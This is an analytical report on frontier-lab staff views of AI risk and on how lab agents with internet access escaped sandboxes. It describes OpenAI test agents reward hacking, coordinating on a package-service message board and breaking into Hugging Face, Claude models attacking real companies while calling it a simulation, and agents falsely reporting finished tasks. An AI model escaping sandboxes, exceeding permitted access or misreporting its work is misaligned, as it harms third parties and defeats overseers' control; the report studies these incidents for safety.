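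## What people inside the leading labs believe and say

Nobody appears to have published an anonymous survey of a random sample of research staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a survey would settle much of the argument about what they think. It could record whether respondents train models or study their safety, whether they can explain why a capable agent might stop people from switching it off, how likely they think a loss of control is, and whether they would stop if every other lab did.

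The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* includes a questionnaire for the companies, with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies and others on outside testing and safety teams. A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees may raise concerns, but it doesn't show how many of them have concerns. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, which proposes a conditional walkout, states that earlier surveys had already shown that researchers have safety concerns. Those surveys mostly reached people who work outside the leading labs.

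The available substitutes are interviews, a joint statement, public testimony and reports of people keeping quiet. In each case, the people chose whether to speak.

### Twenty-five interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that can do AI research. Krueger is the researcher who remembered his colleagues' indifference in Montreal. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to talk.

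Seven participants had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight came from conference workshops on related topics. The team found the other ten through professional contacts or by asking earlier participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject or disagreed with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading labs (the team counted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four others used to work at one. Nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

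Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that this automation would make all the other risks worse. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

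The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because the team looked for people who already worked on or near this subject. The figure also covers only one danger. Some participants worried mainly that the first company to automate its research would gain too much power, which could happen even if its AI obeyed every order.

All seven lab researchers said they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work, and participants from the labs said their leaders encouraged these discussions. One said they took place even among people who were not "believers in AGI". The academics, by contrast, had often given the subject little thought. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all, and another said anyone who raised it at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

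This counts against the idea that lab researchers have never encountered the danger, though that idea fits the academics well. But the sample was only seven people, and it was not random. Even if it had been random, and 35% of lab researchers had never had such discussions, there would be about a 5% chance that all seven would report having them.

Participants offered several reasons for the difference. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. If so, the labs may attract people who are already concerned without making anyone more concerned. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Academics have incentives too. One professor said that colleagues take a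 lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance.

Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. MacKenzie's certainty trough would instead predict more doubt among the people closest to the work.

Lab researchers who knew about the danger differed in how much it alarmed them. One praised their company's leaders for raising these worries themselves, but expected AI to improve gradually, with no sudden moment when somebody "gets it working". This researcher seems to have considered the danger and found it less urgent than many colleagues do. Another opposed fixed limits on what AI may do, because a limit chosen today might look silly later. A third thought checking whether companies obeyed such limits would be a nightmare.

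Field alone analysed the transcripts, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions for its charts, so another analyst might have classified some views differently.

### The joint statement

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The version with 1,171 signatories warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

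In the statement, the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of one (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement contains no probability of disaster and no mention of extinction, internet access or the way labs train agents.

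People with different beliefs could therefore sign it. A researcher who puts the chance of losing control at 1% might still want an emergency brake. Leo Gao of OpenAI, by contrast, commented that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that countries might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, which matters if each lab builds only because it expects the others to.

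The signatories are a minority of the labs' employees. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication has 1,134 names, including 533 people at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories would be half the staff only if Anthropic had 1,066 employees and OpenAI had 660, and both companies are much larger than that. With illustrative headcounts of 4,000 at Anthropic and 6,000 at OpenAI, about 13% and 5.5% of employees would have signed.

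Google is harder to judge because it employs well over 100,000 people and most of the entries do not show which part of the company a person works in. Its 191 signatories are less than 0.2% of its staff, but they must be a much larger share of Google DeepMind.

The many employees who did not sign may have disagreed, or they may have been too busy, thought the request too weak, or preferred not to sign anything political. So these shares are a minimum for the proportion of employees who accept the statement's warning.

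The list also roughly shows how many signatories build models and how many study safety. About 25 job titles mention a team that trains models, such as pretraining or reinforcement learning, and about 40 mention safety, alignment or similar work. Most of the rest are too general to classify, such as "Member of Technical Staff", or are missing. The list includes recruiters and sales staff too.

Capabilities researchers signed, though the list doesn't show what proportion of them did. Several people who direct their work also signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, signed too. Some of the people in charge of building the most capable agents have therefore publicly accepted that AI may advance beyond human control.

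These signatures make it hard to believe that the labs' scientific leaders have never recognised the danger. They are less useful for choosing between the other two explanations, because someone who sees the danger but builds anyway because of competition would sign, and so would someone who thinks today's systems are safe enough to release but wants a way to stop later.

### Coxon's resignation

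Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also signed the statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, as a capabilities researcher rather than a member of a safety team. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts, in which he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the resignation post drew more than 110 million views.

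Coxon wrote that the people building AI, including his colleagues, sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private.

That second claim is hard for outsiders to check, and by September it was at best partly true of executives. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, note that days earlier OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in an essay quoted by Axios that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible" unless people act.

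Several current and former lab employees supported Coxon within days. Zeteo collected most of their replies, and The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder* quotes Samuel Marks.

| Who replied | Work | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10% |
| Samuel Marks | Senior researcher at Anthropic | AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad |
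| Anna Wang | Technical staff at Anthropic, formerly at Google DeepMind | The feeling is common among her peers |
| Drake Thomas | Technical staff at Anthropic | Would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and expects that many colleagues would too |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff at OpenAI | Has no probability for literal extinction, but finds the pace terrifying |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |

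These replies make it very unlikely that Coxon invented the private fear, but they do not show how widespread it is. Hubinger works on this risk, and Turner said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his "day job". It is unclear from their titles whether Wang, Thomas and Wolfe build models or make them safer. People's accounts of what their peers think also depend partly on which colleagues they talk to, and those colleagues may share their interests.

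People can also earnestly believe that AI "could" kill everyone whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

Fortune (2026) compared Hubinger's estimate with AI Impacts' 2022 survey of published researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of AI, leading to extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming, although the numbers are similar, because his is the chance that everyone will die within ten years. The survey question set no deadline and included outcomes that people would survive.

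Other insiders had spoken out before Coxon. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a wave of warnings and resignations in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of September, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high".

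### Who disputed it

Most of the public disagreement came from people outside the labs. President Trump said that week he had no concerns about AI causing extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Gary Marcus also disputed the danger, though not the sincerity of the lab staff who fear it.

No prominent lab colleague seems to have contradicted Coxon's account of what people there believe, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Zeteo set out to collect experts who were warning of the danger, so it would have left out a colleague who wasn't worried. Researchers who think the danger is small also had little to gain by arguing in front of millions of people with a colleague who had just resigned.

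Another objection is that talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes the product sound very powerful. Coxon and Thomas both denied this. Coxon's resignation would be strange marketing, since he publicly called his employer reckless a few weeks before it planned to sell shares. Anthropic's own warnings are harder to interpret. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies disclose risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

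Coxon's explanation of why the labs continue combines two of the rival views. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon said Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab, which is a form of the race argument. But Coxon also warned that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes". Apparently, people can sincerely say that their work might kill everyone without changing what they do.

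### An OpenAI researcher's argument

The *Personal Statement on AI Risk* is the fullest account of the danger by a capabilities researcher. Its author has worked on AI for more than fifteen years, nearly five of them at OpenAI, most recently on pretraining models with less data. The author used to expect language models to become a limited and harmless technology, as earlier kinds of AI had, and still thinks they learn far less efficiently than people. But the author no longer thinks this inefficiency limits the risk much.

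The central argument is short.

1. Training gives models goals that nobody intended, and they often do extreme things to achieve them.
2. The ability to overpower humanity would give a model many new ways to achieve its goals.
3. If a powerful model ever realises that people can no longer constrain it, nobody should be confident that it will go on behaving as intended.

The second step is a one-sentence statement of instrumental convergence. The author also draws a stronger conclusion, that such a model would probably destroy humanity, perhaps through runaway industrialisation that left the planet uninhabitable. The two premises do not establish this, because a model could have unintended goals that are compatible with human survival. The argument also needs a reason to expect goals whose pursuit would be fatal to humanity.

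The author is most worried about testing. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they will behave well in the tests they detect. Developers will create proxy metrics for alignment, and the scores will rise as they do on every other benchmark. The author therefore thinks today's models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour in a test can be trusted as evidence.

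This makes the first premise hard to refute, since the author would discount reassuring results from future models but presumably not alarming ones. Treating them differently is somewhat justified, because a model with hidden aims has a reason to fake good behaviour and usually none to fake bad behaviour.

In the statement, the author also responds to the claim that the summer's attacks were only a security failure. The author agrees that basic precautions could have prevented them, but argues that even somebody who knew about every mistake in advance would not have predicted how the agents behaved, including that some sacrificed themselves for the group.

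According to the author, many AI researchers accept these concerns and know that the hardest version of the alignment problem is unsolved, but carry on because they expect better models to help solve it. The author replies that models may soon slant their advice about alignment to suit their own preferences, if they don't already.

If this description of other researchers is accurate, competition is not the only reason people who see the danger keep building. Someone who expects stronger models to make AI safe has a reason to build them even without rivals. Such a researcher might say they wouldn't stop even if everyone else did, and so might a colleague who thinks the danger is small. A useful survey would therefore have to ask for their reasons too.

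### Silence at work

Public testimony may reveal only part of the concern. In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed had stayed silent about safety in internal meetings, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity. A firm called Movchan Agency published the survey on its blog.

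The question was broader than the headline. It covered concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it would count an engineer who doubted a sales claim about a chatbot's error rate, or someone who kept quiet only once. "AI workers" could also mean employees of any company that makes or uses AI. Without knowing how many people answered, where they worked and how the agency found them, we shouldn't apply the 82% to OpenAI or Anthropic, or treat it as a measure of hidden fear about losing control.

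The result is consistent with the interviews, in which lab researchers described open discussion. It is easier to talk about the distant future over lunch with a manager who enjoys the subject than to tell the same manager that next week's release is unsafe. In the Palisade videos, lab employees said their companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution, which might discourage objections without anyone forbidding them.

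Akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 267 of the 1,134 signatories only as "Anonymous" with an employer. Many of them work at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. They may have feared their employer, but they may equally have wanted to avoid journalists or online abuse.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

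The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company's stated objection was to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

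All three had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but that is unlikely to be the reason, since hundreds of their colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed it too. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share.

Colleagues who see three safety researchers lose their jobs over contact with an outside evaluator may say less to evaluators, and perhaps to reporters and survey-takers, even if the company was in the right. A legitimate rule about confidential information can still frighten people who are unsure where the limit lies.

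### Two opposite biases

People who worry about AI have more reason to speak than people who do not, so public testimony makes worry seem more common than it is. Fear of speaking has the opposite effect, because it keeps some worried people quiet. The two biases do not simply cancel out, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 300 of them fear a catastrophe. If 10% of the worried researchers speak publicly and only 1% of the others do, the public will hear from 30 worried people and 7 calm ones. If fear of retaliation halves the number of worried people who speak, the public will hear from 15 of them instead of 30.

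| | Worried speakers | Calm speakers | Worried share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear of retaliation | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Fear halves the worried speakers | 15 | 7 | 68% |

The true share is 30%, so worried people are overrepresented in both rows, even though the public hears from only 30 or 15 of the 300 worried researchers. Fear brings the share closer to the truth but makes the count less accurate. The share would be correct only if fear silenced nine in ten of the worried people who would otherwise have spoken.

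The public evidence from the labs is therefore a better guide to the minimum number of staff who see a danger than to their share of the workforce. At least some pretraining researchers expect a real chance of catastrophe, and more than a thousand employees accept that AI might outrun human control. A large majority of the people who replied to Coxon were supportive, but that is very weak evidence of what most staff believe.

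Researchers who aren't worried may also keep quiet for social reasons. Anthropic's chief executive publishes essays about losing control of AI, so an engineer there who thinks the danger is exaggerated may not want to say so. This would make concern at Anthropic look more widespread than it is.

Surveys of current staff miss people who have left, such as Coxon and Turner, and the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. If worried people leave more often than their colleagues, and equally worried recruits do not replace them, a later survey would find less concern even if nobody had changed their mind. A good survey would include recent leavers and analyse their answers separately.

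## Internet access and agency: what the labs acknowledged and what followed

A lab's launch documents avoid the hindsight that can affect testimony, because the lab wrote them before anyone knew how its decision would turn out. They may still understate its worries, because a company announcing a product wants to reassure its readers.

### WebGPT, 2021

In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) discussed the danger of live web access in *WebGPT*. They wrote that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a convincing source for its own answer. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model stumbled on it, even if none of the human demonstrators had ever done it.

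The researchers who built WebGPT considered the actual risk from its web access very low. The model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, so it could not edit anything directly. A capable enough system might find a way round that limit, but they thought WebGPT was far too weak to do so. They said developers should face a higher burden of proof before giving stronger models web access, even in training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which are traps that reveal whether a model is trying to exploit its access.

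Jacob Hilton, who helped lead the project, defended it in the discussion of *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He saw it as safety work, meant to make models more truthful and easier for people to check, and thought such a weak model posed very little danger.

Some critics replied that keeping AI off the internet was the most basic precaution. Others objected mainly to training on the live web, because it encourages a model to act on its own, and its actions can have permanent effects that are hard to supervise. The critics' best point was that OpenAI had set no limit for stronger models. Nakano and colleagues wanted the burden of proof to rise, but did not specify which abilities would make web access unacceptable or who would judge the proof. Without a limit, a lab can always decide that its latest model is still weak enough, although a limit set in 2021 might well have been in the wrong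 place.

### ChatGPT plugins, 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use plugins, which connected it to other companies' services for tasks such as booking travel or ordering groceries. OpenAI also provided a web browser and a tool for running code. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), it warned that the model might take mistaken or misaligned actions in new areas, and that plugins might help people commit fraud. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send spam and bypass safety restrictions. Such plugins could also expose the model to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text the model will read.

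OpenAI thought it could manage these risks by releasing plugins gradually, first to a small group of users and developers, and learning from the results. It let the browser retrieve pages but not submit forms, and ran the model's code in a sandbox without internet access.

ChatGPT's browser had much the same limit as WebGPT's, but the limit no longer covered everything the model could do, because plugins were designed to let it carry out transactions through other companies' services. One of the first partners was Zapier, which links thousands of applications, including email.

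### Computer use, 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could look at a screen, move the cursor, click and type. A model with these abilities can fill in almost any form a person can.

In *Developing a computer use model* (2024), Anthropic named prompt injection and misuse, such as spam and fraud, as the main dangers at the time. It added that computer use might worsen the risks once models could contribute to a catastrophe. It judged the release acceptable because the new skill mostly let Claude apply abilities it already had. Its tests still placed the model at level 2 of its safety scale, below the levels that require stronger protections. Anthropic thought it better to start while models were weak and find problems before the risks grew, which is the usual argument for iterative deployment.

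Anthropic did not let Claude use the internet during this training. With an American election approaching, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. It advised developers to run the model on an isolated machine and restrict which sites the model could visit.

Anthropic had come closer than OpenAI to setting a fixed limit, since its safety scale required stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities. But the scale did not specify a point at which Anthropic would withdraw a model's control of a computer. In three years the labs had moved from a model that could not submit a form to one that could operate a computer, and at each step they had explained why this was safe enough for that model.

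### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

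The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but it was connected to an internal service that supplied the software packages the agents needed for their work. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble with this service to May, two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent without internet access gets a task that needs online files. It tries to get out through the package service and fails. |
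| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving notes for one another on the service, which becomes a message board. |
| 26 May | By now, agents have reached the internet through the service. Around this time an OpenAI team notices the message board and the forbidden access. |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to agents in a hacking test that are using the service to communicate and to move through the network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
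| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. Staff discover that somebody or something has gained administrator control of it, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
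| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI's investigators to the test, and they connect it with Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The agents were apparently looking for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might store. This is an instance of reward hacking. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

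Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. In OpenAI's internal runs, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more computing time for reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that worked for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and find the board. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages that drew other agents in.

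Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alarm two days later came from agents' attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI treats as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out that its models were responsible.

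A lack of information does not easily explain what happened after two of the earlier warnings. By 27 June staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using the package service to communicate and move around the network, and on 5 July they found the full takeover of that service. They responded in July by repairing the flaw, removing a shared password and reporting the problem to the service's developer. But they restarted the tests two days later, and within about a day the agents had got out again through a previously unknown flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise at that point that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen it in May.

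A hacking test also produces a lot of behaviour that would be alarming anywhere else, so staff who saw agents scanning a network on 27 June may have thought the agents were doing what the test required. This makes the decision easier to understand, but it also shows that human oversight was weakest in the kind of test where it was most important.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test and cut most of the research environment's outside access. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype itself. The company admitted its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity", so it was willing to slow its research once the danger was public.

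Under OpenAI's longer-term plan, high-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled store of web content for particular tasks. Separate barriers around the sandbox and the wider computer cluster are meant to stop one flaw from exposing the whole system. OpenAI is also extending its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had focused on its staff's use of coding agents and mostly left out research tests. OpenAI calculates that the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

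OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This is the change most relevant to the mistake of 27 June, because in June the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

These measures did not end the problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), on 20 July OpenAI had already described pausing a different model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

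### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes the review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

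Claude's task in the tests was to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network, and it was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests, so Claude did not have to escape to reach the internet.

| Model | What it did | Response when the target seemed real |
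|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in every run that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation |
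| An internal research model | Searched about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The incidents began in April, and nobody noticed them at the time. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of its test records, usually after the tests had ended.

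Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total covers every run in which Claude might have got online, including many in which it may never have tried, so the rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it is on the internet and stuck on a difficult task.

Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed what its instructions told it. This resembles Yann LeCun's view that the summer's incidents came from badly designed sandboxes, and an open connection is bad design. OpenAI's case fits his view less well, because its agents found a flaw that the service's developer hadn't known about.

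In September Anthropic revised its assessment of the models. It had found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed, and had then widened the search to about 481 million records without finding anything else as serious. It had also rerun the incidents from partway through, changing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

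Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. It regretted relying on Claude's own account of what it believed. The restarts also undermined the most encouraging result of July, because the research model that had stopped on its own kept attacking in most of them.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and similar situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do outside a test. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe in Mythos 5.

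Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it changed. The company concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now has a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test and alerts a person, and it asks outside testers to do the following:

- run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each test;
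- have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision;
- make sure that every task has a solution;
- tell the model what it must not do ("you should not access the internet") instead of making a claim about its surroundings that may turn out to be false.

### Whether tests need the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute wanted to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

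That rate is thousands of times higher than the one from Anthropic's review, although the tasks differed and the review covered several models. In these runs, every agent had a working connection, and the only model used was one that Anthropic considers unusually prone to this behaviour.

The institute has a serious reason for allowing access. Testers who seal a model off may underestimate what it could do for a criminal with an ordinary internet connection, and a lab may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. Anthropic raised the same difficulty in July, when it called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. Testers also have practical reasons to allow access, since agents often need to download software and the largest models run on shared servers that are hard to disconnect.

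Critics of OpenAI answered that a tester can copy the necessary software in advance and then disconnect the machine from the internet. The agent could still send queries to a model elsewhere through a simple relay that carries nothing else. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents got out through a service that was online. It would not work for tasks that need the live web, such as testing how a browsing agent treats real websites.

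The institute paused its most dangerous tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September, with monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic also left room for exceptions in August, when it was willing to consider internet access for an outside test if it could reliably detect and stop an agent that left the permitted area.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or an access code, and got round limits on its tool for reading web pages. Nakano and colleagues had worried in 2021 about what a model might do if it could fill in forms. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local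 government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. So a leading lab did adopt a form of boxing for its own tests, while its customers' agents stayed online. Anthropic can defend the difference, because released models have safeguards that test versions often lack. But if even a test of ordinary web tasks needs a closed environment, the safety of customers' agents depends heavily on those safeguards.

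### Safeguards inside and outside the labs

Both companies argue that their public products are safer than the models in these incidents. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its coding product could cut attempts to break into outside systems during the hacking test to less than 1% of the earlier rate. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July.

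If that is right, the danger is greatest inside the labs, where staff use the newest models before anyone has tested them thoroughly. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, made this point at a briefing in Washington on 29 September, saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" and that models inside the labs have not necessarily been through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but did not name one.

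OpenAI had already said publicly in July, before Chan's remarks, that it left its safeguards off deliberately, and Anthropic had made a similar admission. This is reasonable up to a point, because a filter that stops a model from hacking also stops testers from measuring how well it can hack. But it leaves the most capable and least familiar models with the fewest protections, which is the opposite of the rising burden of proof that Nakano and colleagues had recommended. With the safeguards off, monitoring matters more, since a monitor can watch a model without disrupting the test.

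Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies investigating themselves and from hacking tests. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, is a useful exception. The team gave agents email accounts, a chat service, lasting memory and control of a computer, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

The paper describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away private information and damaged the systems they ran on. Some reported that they had finished a task when they had not. When someone other than its owner asked one agent to keep a secret, the agent disabled its own email program, but the message containing the secret remained on the mail server.

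These agents caused harm because they were confused about whom they worked for and did not understand the effects of their actions, which took no great hacking skill. The researchers were looking for failures, so the eleven cases cannot show how often such failures happen in normal use. But the cases do make it harder to believe that the failures are confined to models that a lab has told to hack something.

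The agents' failures also give little support to the fear of a system that wants power. Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its incidents had any goal beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to trying to pass the test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that future models that pursue their goals with the same determination could cause a catastrophe if those goals conflict with human interests. It expects more escapes, because securing computers well enough to contain such models will probably take years and the models are improving faster than that.

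### Ignorance, misjudgement or accepted risk

OpenAI's researchers explained in 2021, in a paper on WebGPT, how training might teach a model to misuse the web, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that computer use could make later models more dangerous. So at least some people at the labs understood the danger. But the WebGPT researchers were not the people answering alarms on a Saturday in June 2026. One team at a company can know about a risk while another acts as if unaware of it, as happened at OpenAI with the message board.

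The better explanation is that the labs considered the risk and misjudged it. The reasoning about WebGPT was probably correct for that model. The mistake came later, when the labs trusted a single barrier to hold models whose main skill in these tests was finding flaws in barriers. Anthropic's behaviour earlier in the year fits this explanation well. In April it made security a priority across the company, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and paused most new product features. A company that didn't care about the risk would hardly have done this. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

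OpenAI's conduct in June and July comes closest to accepting a known risk. It wrote that its controls had "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. By 5 July it should have known that something in its tests had taken over the service between the agents and the internet. OpenAI repaired the faults it could see and carried on. Staff may have believed that the repairs were enough, which would make this another misjudgement, but they had much less excuse for it than in May.

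Both companies stopped valuable work within days, which shows that they could have done so earlier. The speed of their response does not show when they recognised the danger, because a lab that had just understood it would act the same way as one that had understood it for years and now had the White House and the press watching.

The accounts also come from companies with legal and reputational interests to protect, and they describe decisions but not what the people who made them believed. METR may be able to find out more about Anthropic, which has agreed to let METR's investigators examine records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information.

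## Maximising metrics: what the labs have published and what they still do

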